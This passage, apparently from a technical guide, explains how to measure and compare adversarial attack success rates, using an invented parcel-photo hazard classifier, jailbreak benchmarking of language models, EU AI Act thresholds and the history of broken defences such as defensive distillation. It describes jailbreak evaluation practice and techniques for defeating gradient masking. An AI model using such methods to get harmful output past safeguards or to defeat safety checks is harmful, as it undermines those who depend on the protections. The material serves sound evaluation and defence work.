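Of the 950 photos that the classifier reads correctly, 95 show a hazard label. The first attack makes the classifier read 76 of these (80%) as "no hazard". It also flips 304 of the 855 photos of harmless parcels (35.6%). The overall rate of 40% is accurate but nearly useless, because a smuggler wants to alter the photos that show a hazard label, where the rate is 80%. Most of the successful flips are harmless parcels that the classifier now sends to a cage, which is a nuisance but not what the company fears.

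The average also depends on the mix of photos, even when the classifier and the attack stay the same. If only one correctly read photo in a hundred showed a hazard label, as might happen with real uploads, the overall rate would be 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 35.6%, or about 36%. In a sample where half did, it would be about 58%.

Some researchers calculate a rate for each class and then average the rates, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated attacks on software that recognises vehicles in radar images. Its headline "fooling rate" of 69.1% is the share of originally correct images in each class that the attack flipped, averaged over the classes. In the parcel run, the same method with two classes, hazard and harmless, gives 58%. This is fairer to rare classes, but the company would still not learn from the average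 that the rate for hazard labels is 80%.

A breakdown by class can also expose bad test inputs. In the set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reread, the rate of compliance without any attack reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Several requests in that category were innocuous, such as a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

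For the parcel test, the team reports a separate rate for each hazard label, including flammable diamonds, and keeps the harmless parcels as a control. The rate for a rare class is less certain because it is based on few photos, which affects how many photos of that class the team has to collect.

### Repeated attempts at one goal

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that for language models, "attack success rate" usually means the share of goals the attacker achieves, although the phrase suggests the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is one harmful request, and the tester may try many times to get an answer to it.

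In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the testers gave the new method many more attempts. For each request, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. An automatic scorer picked the most promising response, and the testers counted a success if a judge accepted it. This comes close to counting a success whenever any of the 392 responses works. For the older method, they collected one response per request.

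If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With p at 1% and K at 392, that is 98%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the same calculation for 1, 90 and 400 tries, with results of about 1%, 60% and 98%. So a large part of the gap between 89% and 31% could come from how successes were counted, and we can't tell from the two figures which method is better. The testers could have made a fairer comparison by trying 392 of the 500 versions of each request that the older method had generated on the way to its final one.

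The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n converts a one-try success rate p into the rate of at least one success in n tries only if every goal has the same chance of success. Suppose one try succeeds on 20% of goals on average. After 49 tries, the rate is still 20% if a fifth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, but it is almost 100% if every goal has a 20% chance. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment, the one-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as they made the model's responses more random. The extra randomness gave many requests that had previously failed every time a small chance of success.

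The benign baseline needs the same number of tries as the attack. In the study with the 160 requests, one model complied with 31% of them when the testers asked once and changed nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model 50 times per request, with its randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83%. The best attack in the original study had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference, but an attack that beats 31% may have added very little to simply repeating the request.

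Resubmitting an identical file to an ordinary classifier gives the same result, so the repeated attempts have to come from the attack program, which may start its search from many random points. Suppose the team's program makes 20 starts on each of the 950 photos, or 19,000 in all, and 1,900 of them succeed, spread over 380 photos. The success rate is 10% per start and 40% per photo. The team should report the 40% figure for the white-box attacker, who can make all 20 attempts in private and upload only one that worked. For a sender who has to upload every attempt, K can't be larger than the number of uploads the app allows.

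More tries also give the script more chances to record a success by mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applies the same formula to these errors. If a script wrongly accepts 1% of failed tries and its mistakes are independent, it will report a success on about 18% of the photos where all 20 tries failed.

### Comparing published rates

Two success rates with the same denominator and the same number of tries may still describe attackers with different limits. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys 20 attacks that work without access to a model's internals, and notes which of three conditions each attack's inventors required for a success: a wrong label, a cap on queries and a cap on the size of the change. Only two attacks had to meet all three. Nine needed a wrong label and a small enough change, with no cap on queries, and six needed only a wrong label. Two others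 did not require a wrong label, because their inventors reported the typical size of the change instead of a success rate.

The survey's main example is a pair of attacks on the same network, Inception v3. The Square attack had a success rate of 92.2%, and ZO-ADMM had 100% (the survey's own table of results has 98%). These rates aren't directly comparable, because the Square attack had to keep the L2 distance within 5, while ZO-ADMM had no limit and its successes may include many changes far larger than 5. Suppose, for illustration, that only 60 of every 100 ZO-ADMM successes were within that distance. Its success rate under the Square attack's rule would then be at least 60%, since it might do better if its search aimed for that limit.

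The success rate of even a single attack depends on the perturbation limit. In the same survey, the Square attack succeeds against Inception v3 92.2% of the time with an L2 limit of 5 and 99.7% of the time with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

Success rates measured under unequal limits can sometimes still show which attack is stronger. Suppose one attack reaches 92% under a strict limit, and another reaches only 80% on the same networks and photos under a looser limit that allows all the same changes and more. The first attack is stronger under the looser limit, because its altered photos would also be allowed there and would still score 92%. Square and ZO-ADMM can't be ranked this way, because the attack with the higher rate had the looser limit.

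Fenaux and Kerschbaum ran into the same difficulty when they compared attacks that go through a substitute model. The three with the most results averaged 93%, 80% and 72%. The first could change every pixel value by 10/256, the second could change 1,024 pixels by any amount, and the paper on the third didn't specify a limit. Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the comparison disparate and suspect that the limits explain part of the ranking. The averages also cover different networks. The attack that averaged 72% reached 82% and 90% on two networks, but its average includes 45.4% on Inception-v3, where the attack that averaged 80% wasn't tested. No network in the table has a result for both attacks, so there is no good reason to rank one above the other.

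Image size can change an attack's success rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked networks at each size. The higher the resolution, the less distortion they needed to reach a given success rate. At a fixed distortion, the same attack would therefore tend to succeed more often on larger images.

Suppose a supplier offers the parcel company a replacement classifier with an "attack success rate of 12%", another invented figure. The team shouldn't compare this with the 40% from the company's own run, because the supplier may have used a smaller ε, a single attack, one start per photo, or a sample with very few hazard labels. If the supplier shares its per-photo log, the team can recalculate figures such as the denominator and the rate for each class. But the log can't provide results for attacks the supplier never ran, so for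 a fair comparison the team has to run the company's test case on the new classifier.

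## Choosing the pass mark and the number of inputs

The parcel classifier fails if the attack succeeds on more than 5% of photos of flammable diamonds. Nobody has yet given a reason for the 5% or decided how many photos to use. The two decisions depend on each other, because the closer the attack's success rate is to the limit, the more photos the team needs to tell whether it is above or below.

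### Grounds for a limit

The company could start from expected harm. If smugglers make N attempts a year, a share p of them succeed, and each success costs c on average, then

$$\text{expected yearly loss}=N\times p\times c.$$

Suppose there are 500 attempts a year, and one in 10,000 boxes of petrol that travel as ordinary freight causes a fire costing €4 million. Each successful attempt then costs €400 on average. If the company will accept an expected loss of €10,000 a year, the highest tolerable success rate is 10,000/(500 × 400), or 5%. All these figures are invented.

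The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how much the 5% depends on guesses. The number of attempts depends on the success rate, since people share tricks that work. With 5,000 attempts, a 5% success rate costs €100,000. The rate per photo may also differ from the rate per attempt. A smuggler with a copy of the model can test altered photos at home and upload only one that works. Nearly every attempt then succeeds, and 500 attempts cost close to €200,000.

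The average also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. With 25 successes a year, the chance of a fire is about 0.25% a year, and a fire would cost €4 million. A large insurer could treat that risk as an expense of €10,000 a year, but a small company might not survive the loss.

In its guidance on prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into a language model's input, the OWASP AI Exchange weighs severity against likelihood. The system fails if the harm is too severe to accept, given how likely someone is to present the attack. Testers should assume that attackers already know the attack, so the likelihood is high whenever attackers control the input directly, as parcel senders do. The guidance also warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom observed them. By that rule, the company can't excuse a possible fire by pointing out that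 the attack succeeded for only 3% of photos.

Another option is to require that a new version do no worse than the old one. This needs no estimate of harm, and it catches updates that accidentally weaken the classifier. But if the old version was bad, the new one may be equally bad. Small losses can also add up. If the company dismisses a loss of one point per release as probable noise, a rate of 3% can become 8% after five releases. Comparing every release with the same reference version prevents this drift but doesn't show that the reference was good enough.

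The company could also look at the best published models, such as those ranked on RobustBench. The 2024 record-holder, by Bartoldson and colleagues, got about 26% of CIFAR-10 images wrong under attack, and they estimated that people would get about 10% wrong. That network would therefore have failed a 5% limit, and people probably would have too.

Those numbers don't carry over to the parcel test, which uses larger photos and counts only "no hazard" as an error. A published record also suggests only what is achievable, not what the company should accept. If the best available model let through a quarter of the petrol, the company would have reason to stop relying on the photo alone rather than accept that rate.

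### Whether a law or standard supplies the number

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, sets no percentage that would settle the company's argument over the pass mark. In the April 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of all three. Their safeguards must, where appropriate, address adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name. Developers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness.

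Article 9, on risk management, is more useful for a test plan. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which follows the text as amended in July 2026, developers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. They must also reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable. The law therefore requires developers to set a threshold before the test, but doesn't specify its value. Both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so the parcel company would have to check whether its classifier is one.

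Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including robustness and cybersecurity. A developer who follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a May 2026 draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, is the closest standard to an evasion test. It has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria, so a team in Europe should look there for any figure once the final version appears. The draft may still change, and publication is planned for January 2027. Its introduction states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and it allows developers to replace techniques they can't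 reasonably use with other measures if they justify the choice in writing. Other parts of the European programme are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the project on accuracy.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, is mainly about method. Part 1, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), gives background on existing ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Part 3, on statistical methods, was a draft for comment in December 2025 and had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. ISO/IEC says it covers how to select, apply and manage such methods. A team can expect the series to help with measuring a rate, but it may not help with deciding what rate to tolerate.

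NIST offers no universal figure either. Its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from 2023, leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance.

There is a decent reason for the gap. In a white paper on European AI standards, Galisai (2026) argues that general standards should define the process and the evidence, while sector profiles set the thresholds and acceptance criteria. A 5% error rate has different consequences for parcels than for tumours, so a single number for all classifiers would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Without a single number, though, a company can follow the process faithfully and still choose a convenient limit. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and hope to inform the benchmarks that Article 15 calls for.

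### When the attacker chooses the photo

A more basic objection applies to any percentage, whatever its origin. A success rate of 3% is an average over photos drawn at random, but a smuggler will pick a photo on which the attack works. On this view, the average is not the smuggler's chance of success, and a low average is no evidence of security.

The rate describes a random draw by definition. In the parcel app, the attacker largely chooses the input, because a sender decides on the box, the light, the angle and which of several photos to upload. Attackers elsewhere have less choice. For example, someone who wants to stream a particular boxing match has to get that broadcast past the filter, and can't switch to one that the filter handles badly.

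The argument assumes that an attacker who can choose a photo can also find a weak one, which requires an easy way to search. A smuggler with a copy of the model can test photos in private and, at a 3% success rate, needs about 33 on average to find one that works. If the smuggler has only the app, the company can count every upload, and a failed attempt may lead a clerk to inspect the box.

Suppose such a smuggler uploads altered versions of 50 photos, the attack succeeds on 3% of photos, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one success is

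$$1-0.97^{50}\approx 0.78.$$

A classifier that resists the attack on 97% of photos therefore fails against this smuggler about four times in five. That figure assumes that the photos succeed or fail independently. Fifty snapshots of one box in one hallway will tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always do, the smuggler's chance stays at 3%. A smuggler who varies the box and the lighting gets closer to 78%, and one who has learned what kind of photo works may do better.

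Uploading the same altered photo 50 times doesn't help the smuggler, because an ordinary classifier is deterministic and a file that fails once will fail every time. The 3% is the share of photos for which the attack works, not the chance that a given file gets through on each upload. The smuggler can run the attack program again on the original photo to produce a new file, but the team's program already tries many starting points for each photo and counts a success if any of them works. If more starting points produce more successes, the 3% was too low.

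Given this objection, the 3% average can't be read as the chance that a determined smuggler gets through. It still measures how much searching the attacker has to do. Cutting the rate from 3% to 0.1% raises the average search from 33 photos to 1,000. Whether 1,000 is enough depends on the limits the app imposes.

The company can build those limits into the pass mark. If a sender gets K independent photos and the company wants the chance of any success to stay below q, the rate per photo must satisfy

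$$p\le 1-(1-q)^{1/K}.$$

For q = 5%, this gives a pass mark of 5% with one photo, 1.0% with five and 0.1% with 50. A 5% pass mark makes sense for senders who get one upload per parcel and can't test their photo beforehand. With five uploads, a smuggler could get through up to 23% of the time at the same pass mark.

### The case for zero tolerance

If an attacker needs only one weak photo, perhaps one should be enough to fail the system. ETSI defines the verdict on a test case this way, and the OWASP evasion test applies the same rule where a single success would do unacceptable harm. Zero tolerance also avoids disputes over whether a result of 4.8% is really under 5%.

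The usual objection is that every tested model may fail it. Even the 2024 record-holder fell far short. A criterion that every candidate fails doesn't help the company choose between them, and developers get little credit under it for cutting a rate from 30% to 3%.

Zero tolerance also lets a team improve its chance of passing by testing fewer photos. If the attack's true success rate is 3%, a team that tests 10 photos has a 74% chance of seeing no success, while a team that tests 100 has a 5% chance. The same classifier is therefore likely to pass the smaller test and fail the larger one. Fixing the number of photos in advance removes the incentive to test fewer, but it also turns the rule from a requirement that no weak photo exists into a limit on the success rate, which is stricter the more photos are tested.

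The reply shows that zero tolerance is a poor way to grade classifiers, but not that the harm is tolerable. If petrol must never travel by air as ordinary freight, and every available classifier sometimes lets it through, then the classifier can't be the only check. Lowering the pass mark until a classifier passes would hide this useful finding from the failed test.

The parcel company keeps the 5% limit on the rate, based on the written assumptions that a sender gets one upload per parcel and that most smugglers won't have the model file. But it tolerates no universal perturbation (a single pattern that fools the classifier when added to most photos), because one skilled person could publish it and any sender could then use it without searching for their own.

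### What 200 photos can show

Suppose the developers revise the model, the team attacks 200 photos of flammable diamonds, and the classifier labels six of them "no hazard" (again an invented result). The measured rate is 3%, and a manager might reasonably think the classifier has passed.

But the hypothesis was about all such photos, and these 200 are a sample. In their medical example, Chouldechova and colleagues call a test of statistical significance the minimum before generalising from a sample. The team has to ask how high the true success rate could be and still produce a result this good by luck. If the true rate were exactly 5%, six or fewer successes in 200 would occur about 12% of the time, so the team can't rule out that rate.

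The team can raise the assumed rate until the result becomes implausible. The usual convention draws the line at 5%, so the upper bound u is the rate that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{200}{i}\,u^{i}(1-u)^{200-i}=0.05.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly i successes when the true rate is u. The solution is about 5.8%. This is called a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound because a bound calculated this way falls below the true rate in at most 5% of samples. (This 5% equals the pass mark only by coincidence.) Since 5.8% is above the 5% limit, the test has not shown that the classifier meets it.

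It has not shown that the classifier exceeds the limit either, because the corresponding lower bound is about 1.3%. Under the draft test case, the system fails "if the rate is above 5%", where "the rate" could mean the measured rate, the upper bound or the lower bound. The revised model passes if the test uses the measured rate or the lower bound, but not if it uses the upper bound. The upper bound is the sensible choice for a security test, because the company is claiming that the system is safe. The report should still call this result inconclusive, because "failed" would suggest that the team had found a rate above the limit.

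When the attack never succeeds, the bound has a simple form. With a true rate of p, the chance of no success in n photos is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If none of 300 photos succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. For the same reason, the one-in-a-billion fault from the beginning needs three billion random trials.

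The rule gives a quick check on whether a test can succeed. To show a rate below 5%, the team needs at least 59 photos, even if the attack fails on every one. If the company has only 40 photos of corrosive diamonds and the attack fails on all of them, the test shows only that the rate is below 7.2%, so the team would need more photos to meet a 5% limit for that label.

All these bounds apply only to the attack that the team ran, since a better attack would have a higher rate. They are also valid only if the script judges each photo correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that confidence intervals account for sampling variation, not systematic mismeasurement. In the earlier example, the script's false positives turned a true rate of 3% into a measured 4.8%. Testing 100,000 photos would have produced a very narrow interval around 4.8%.

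### How many photos to collect

Testing only the minimum of 59 photos is a bad plan, because the classifier would fail if a single attack succeeded. A team should use enough photos that a classifier it would be happy to accept is likely to pass. At every sample size in the table, the classifier passes only if the 95% upper bound is at or below 5%.

| Photos tested | Most successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
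|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 55% |
| 200 | 4 | 28% | 95% |
| 500 | 16 | 67% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% | over 99% |

A classifier with a true rate of 3% is under the limit, but when tested on 200 photos it misses the pass mark nearly three times in four. The revised parcel model may be such a classifier. If the company expects a rate near 3%, it should collect about 1,000 photos, whereas 200 would be enough for a rate near 1%. The cost of the photos therefore depends partly on how close to the limit the developers are willing to be.

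Adding photos after an inconclusive result until the bound drops below 5% has the same flaw as repeating the test until the system passes. The team can instead plan two stages from the start, for example 200 photos and then 800 more if needed, but it has to split the permitted 5% risk of a false pass between them. If it allows 2.5% for each stage, it has to use a 97.5% bound at each stage, which is slightly higher than the 95% bound.

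#### Near-duplicates

The formulas treat each photo as separate evidence. Suppose the 200 photos show only 20 boxes, with ten photos of each, and the attack works on either all the photos of a box or none. If the attack never works, the team has evidence from only 20 boxes, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 14%, not the 1.5% that the formula gives for 200 photos.

Real snapshots are usually somewhere in between. Statisticians describe how alike they are with a correlation ρ, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones. With m photos per box, n photos are worth roughly

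$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten photos per box and a correlation of 0.5, 200 photos are worth about 36, too few to show a rate below 5% even with a perfect result.

The simplest remedy is to draw one photo per sender. If photos are too scarce for that, the team can calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole boxes instead of single photos. Cropped or brightened copies of a photo add even less information than a second snapshot. Near-duplicates of training photos are a separate problem because the classifier may do better on them than on new uploads, and the team can't detect this with any sample-size formula.

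### Many test cases and two versions

The parcel company will eventually have more than one test case, for different hazard labels and kinds of change. Suppose it has 20 and launches a version of the classifier only if that version passes all of them. The company doesn't need stricter bounds than it would for a single test case. A version that exceeds the limit in one test case has at most a 5% chance of passing that test case, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20.

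When there are many test cases, a good classifier can fail one by chance. With 1,000 photos per test case and a true rate of 3% everywhere, the chance of passing each is 94%, but the chance of passing all 20 is only 0.94²⁰, or 29%, if the results are independent. The company should either collect more photos or expect some false alarms. It shouldn't drop a test case because the classifier failed it. For tests of AI agents, the OWASP AI Exchange asks teams to define their minimum coverage up front and to report the threats they left untested as findings, which would work equally well here.

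Selecting results afterwards creates the opposite problem. If the true rate sits exactly at the limit in all 20 test cases, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a supplier who advertises only that one hasn't shown much. To get 20 bounds that all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the team can divide the permitted 5% error by 20 (the Bonferroni correction). Each bound then has a 0.25% chance of error. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the rule of three becomes a rule of six, which only doubles the number of photos needed.

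To compare two versions, the team should attack both on the same photos and compare the results photo by photo. In an invented run on 500 photos, the attack succeeds on 40 with the old version (8%) and on 25 with the new one (5%). If the team treats these results as two separate samples, the improvement is doubtful, because two equally robust versions would show a gap this large by chance about 5% of the time.

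Now suppose the log shows that 22 photos fool both versions, 18 fool only the old one and 3 fool only the new one. Only the 21 photos that fool just one version help to show which is more robust. If the versions were equally robust, each of these photos would be equally likely to fool either one, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 3, in either direction, would then be about 0.15%. The evidence for an improvement is now strong, although the totals haven't changed.

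This calculation is McNemar's test. Pairing doesn't always help so much. If only 5 photos had fooled both versions, 35 would have fooled only the old one and 20 only the new one, and a split that uneven occurs by chance about 6% of the time. The company may also want to look at the 20 photos that fooled only the new version before calling it an improvement.

### Tuning to the pass mark

Once developers know the pass mark, they will work towards it. A pass mark is partly meant to encourage this, but a classifier can get better at the test without getting much better at resisting evasion.

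The crudest way is to reuse the test photos. Suppose the developers submit 20 candidate versions, each with a true attack success rate just over 5%, and the team tests each on 200 photos. A candidate passes if four or fewer attacks succeed, which happens by luck about 2.6% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 41%. Using the same 200 photos every time makes the results less independent, but it also lets the developers look at the photos that failed and fix those specifically, which is a worse problem.

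They can also exploit the success condition by lowering the score that a photo needs to count as "flammable". This makes "no hazard" rarer, with or without an attack, but sends more harmless parcels to a cage. The control run on harmless parcels therefore needs its own pass mark, such as the classifier sending no more than 1% of them to a cage.

A subtler form of tuning is to train on the test's exact attack and budget. A parcel classifier trained at 8/255 might do much worse at 10/255, as the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues did just beyond its own limit. The team already reports the rates at 2, 4 and 16 grey levels, which would reveal such a sudden drop.

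The company can tell developers the pass mark and hide only the test photos. Developers need to know what they are aiming for, and Article 9 requires a threshold defined in advance for high-risk systems. The team gives developers a separate set of photos for practice, keeps the final set hidden, and records how many candidates it has tested on the final set. Once developers have seen results for individual photos in the final set, the team moves those photos to the practice set and tests the next version on a new sample.

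## When a low success rate only shows a weak attack

If an attack gets only 3% of photos past the parcel classifier, either the classifier is robust or the attack is weak, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Researchers have often mistaken a weak attack for a robust classifier. Attack success rates against many published defences were low at first but rose steeply once somebody wrote a better attack, so a test case needs criteria for the attack as well as for the classifier.

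### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of photos that it labels correctly and that no change within the budget can flip. Testers can rarely try every allowed change, so they run an attack instead. If the attack flips a photo, that photo is vulnerable, provided the script judged it correctly. If the attack fails, the photo may be safe, or the attack may have missed a change that works. The tester counts it as robust either way, so

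$$R_{\text{measured}}=R_{\text{true}}+m,$$

where m is the share of photos that some allowed change would flip but the attack did not. Since m can't be negative, the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. In the run on 1,000 parcel photos, adding a second attack lowered this bound from 57% to 47.5%.

A confidence interval doesn't cover this error. The 95% interval around 47.5% runs from about 44% to 51%. It estimates the share of photos that would withstand these two attacks if the team ran them on the whole pool, and it doesn't account for m. Suppose an allowed change exists that would turn 30% of photos of flammable diamonds into "no hazard", but the attack finds it for only one vulnerable photo in ten. The team sees about 30 successes in 1,000, fewer than the 38 its plan allows, and the upper confidence bound is about 4%. The classifier passes, and a larger sample would only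 make that result look more convincing.

Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, but measuring worst-case performance requires finding the most damaging change to each input. That search can fail without any sign of the failure in the results.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case began with *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which proposed defensive distillation. A developer trains one network, records the scores it gives each training image, and trains a second network of the same shape on those scores instead of the plain labels. During both rounds of training, the softmax function divides the network's raw scores by a temperature constant, T. The developer resets T to 1 when the second network goes into use.

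The test used an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot. It was run on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with every image targeted at all nine wrong classes, for 900 targets per dataset. The attack could alter at most 112 values per image. With T at 100, its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy hardly changed. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

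In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) slightly modified a standard attack and made a distilled network classify 96.4% of images as the wrong digit they had chosen, as reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 out of 784. A few weeks later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented three stronger attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. All three succeeded against distilled networks 100% of the time, on digits and on CIFAR-10.

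That 100% isn't directly comparable with the original 0.45%, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the change was. But the changes were small. On an undefended digit network, their L0 attack had to change 16 pixels on average to produce a randomly chosen wrong digit, and it did only slightly worse on a distilled network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which proposes a repaired version, concedes that the original "can now be evaded".

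### How a classifier hides its gradients

Distillation had made the attacker's search fail without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, in which the classifier has no useful gradients for building such examples.

1. Because training divided the raw scores by 100, the network learned to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner added up the sizes of the raw scores for each image and got 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.
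2. In use, nothing divides the scores any more. If "7" would have led "1" by 5 points in an ordinary network, it now leads by about 500, and softmax gives the losing digit a value of roughly e^−500, or 10^−217.
3. The gradient of the error shrinks along with that value. An ordinary 32-bit number can't be smaller than about 10^−45, so the computer stores the gradient as exactly zero.
4. The attack program needs the gradient to choose a direction for each pixel. With a gradient of zero, it has no direction to move in and stops where it started.

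Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which one is highest, so the network assigns the same labels, and an altered image that fooled it before still fools it afterwards. An attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the raw scores by 100 before applying softmax.

In the 2015 paper, the distilled network's average gradient was below 10^−40 on 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. The paper presented these vanishing gradients as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to changes in its input.

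Dividing the scores did not make every attack succeed. The fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. A version of the original attack that used raw scores also failed, but because it gave equal weight to every score, including those of digits the network had no chance of predicting. A defence can therefore defeat several attacks by accident, and a second failed attack adds little evidence of robustness unless someone understands why it failed.

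The parcel company's developers could mask gradients accidentally. Suppose they add a step that rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 grey levels, spaced 17 apart, hoping to remove small changes. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can still change almost any pixel value enough that it rounds to a neighbouring level, and the classifier then receives a change of 17 instead of 8.

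### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The defenses in seven of them relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these defenses completely and one partly, under each paper's own limits on the attacker.

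Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which a defence's design hides the gradient, and each needs a different remedy:

- A step such as rounding has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real step when computing the label but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a step that barely alters the photo, the approximation can be to leave the step out. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but over many iterations it is good enough.
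- Random steps, such as resizing each photo by a random amount, give a different gradient every time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws before each move.
- Long chains of computation make the gradient explode or shrink to nothing. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

One of the nine papers dismissed an attack over many random draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

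After that, researchers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences. Almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still found every defence substantially weaker than reported, using only well-known techniques.

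The first three rows of the table come from the 2018 study and the others from the 2020 one.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After a better attack | What was wrong with the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | The attack handled the encoded pixels badly |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | The attack fitted only a few fixed random patterns |
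| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | No attack went through the image-cleaning step |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | The gradient was valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | The calculation was numerically unstable |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | The attack took ten steps, all too short |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | The test averaged finished attacks instead of gradients |

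Measured robustness can depend heavily on an attack's ordinary settings, as it did for ensemble diversity, a defence that combines several networks and trains them to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. Making each step of the attack three times as long cut robust accuracy from 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 50 brought it to 20%, and 250 steps brought it to 10%. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then added a different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image far away and moves back towards the original. This reduced robust accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the remaining images reduced it to 0%.

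The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5. This was a warning sign that the attack was weak, because that budget lets an attacker turn every image plain grey, which limits any classifier to 10%. The paper nevertheless presented its accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, citing how quickly accuracy fell as the budget grew.

All thirteen defences failed, but that doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the papers to illustrate different ideas. However, they chose the papers before knowing the results, and expert reviewers had accepted all thirteen. Mixup inference fell only to about the 42.5% that its underlying network scored on its own. In the 2018 study, two of the nine papers held up, and both used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The better one kept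 47% at 8/255. This may not be the true figure, but it had held up against people who were trying hard to lower it.

### Checks on the attack

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turns this history into a checklist. Many of its items compare two runs, one of which should succeed more often. If it succeeds less often, something is wrong with the attack.

| What the team should find | Likely fault if it doesn't |
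|---|---|
| More steps or a larger budget never lowers the success rate | The search gets stuck, or the program loses successes it had already found |
| Doubling the number of steps changes little | The attack stopped too early |
| With no limit on the change, the attack always succeeds | The attack is broken or badly applied |
| White-box attacks beat black-box ones, photo by photo | The classifier masks its gradients |
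| Many small steps beat one large step | The search gets stuck close to the original photo |
| Random changes find nothing that the attack missed | The gradient points in useless directions |
| The attack works on the same model without its defence | The attack is faulty, or something other than the defence is blocking it |

An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, because it can swap in a different photo. A white-box attack should also be stronger than a black-box one, but in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, the white-box attack left the defense with 80% accuracy, while a black-box attack using altered images made on a different model cut it to 67%.

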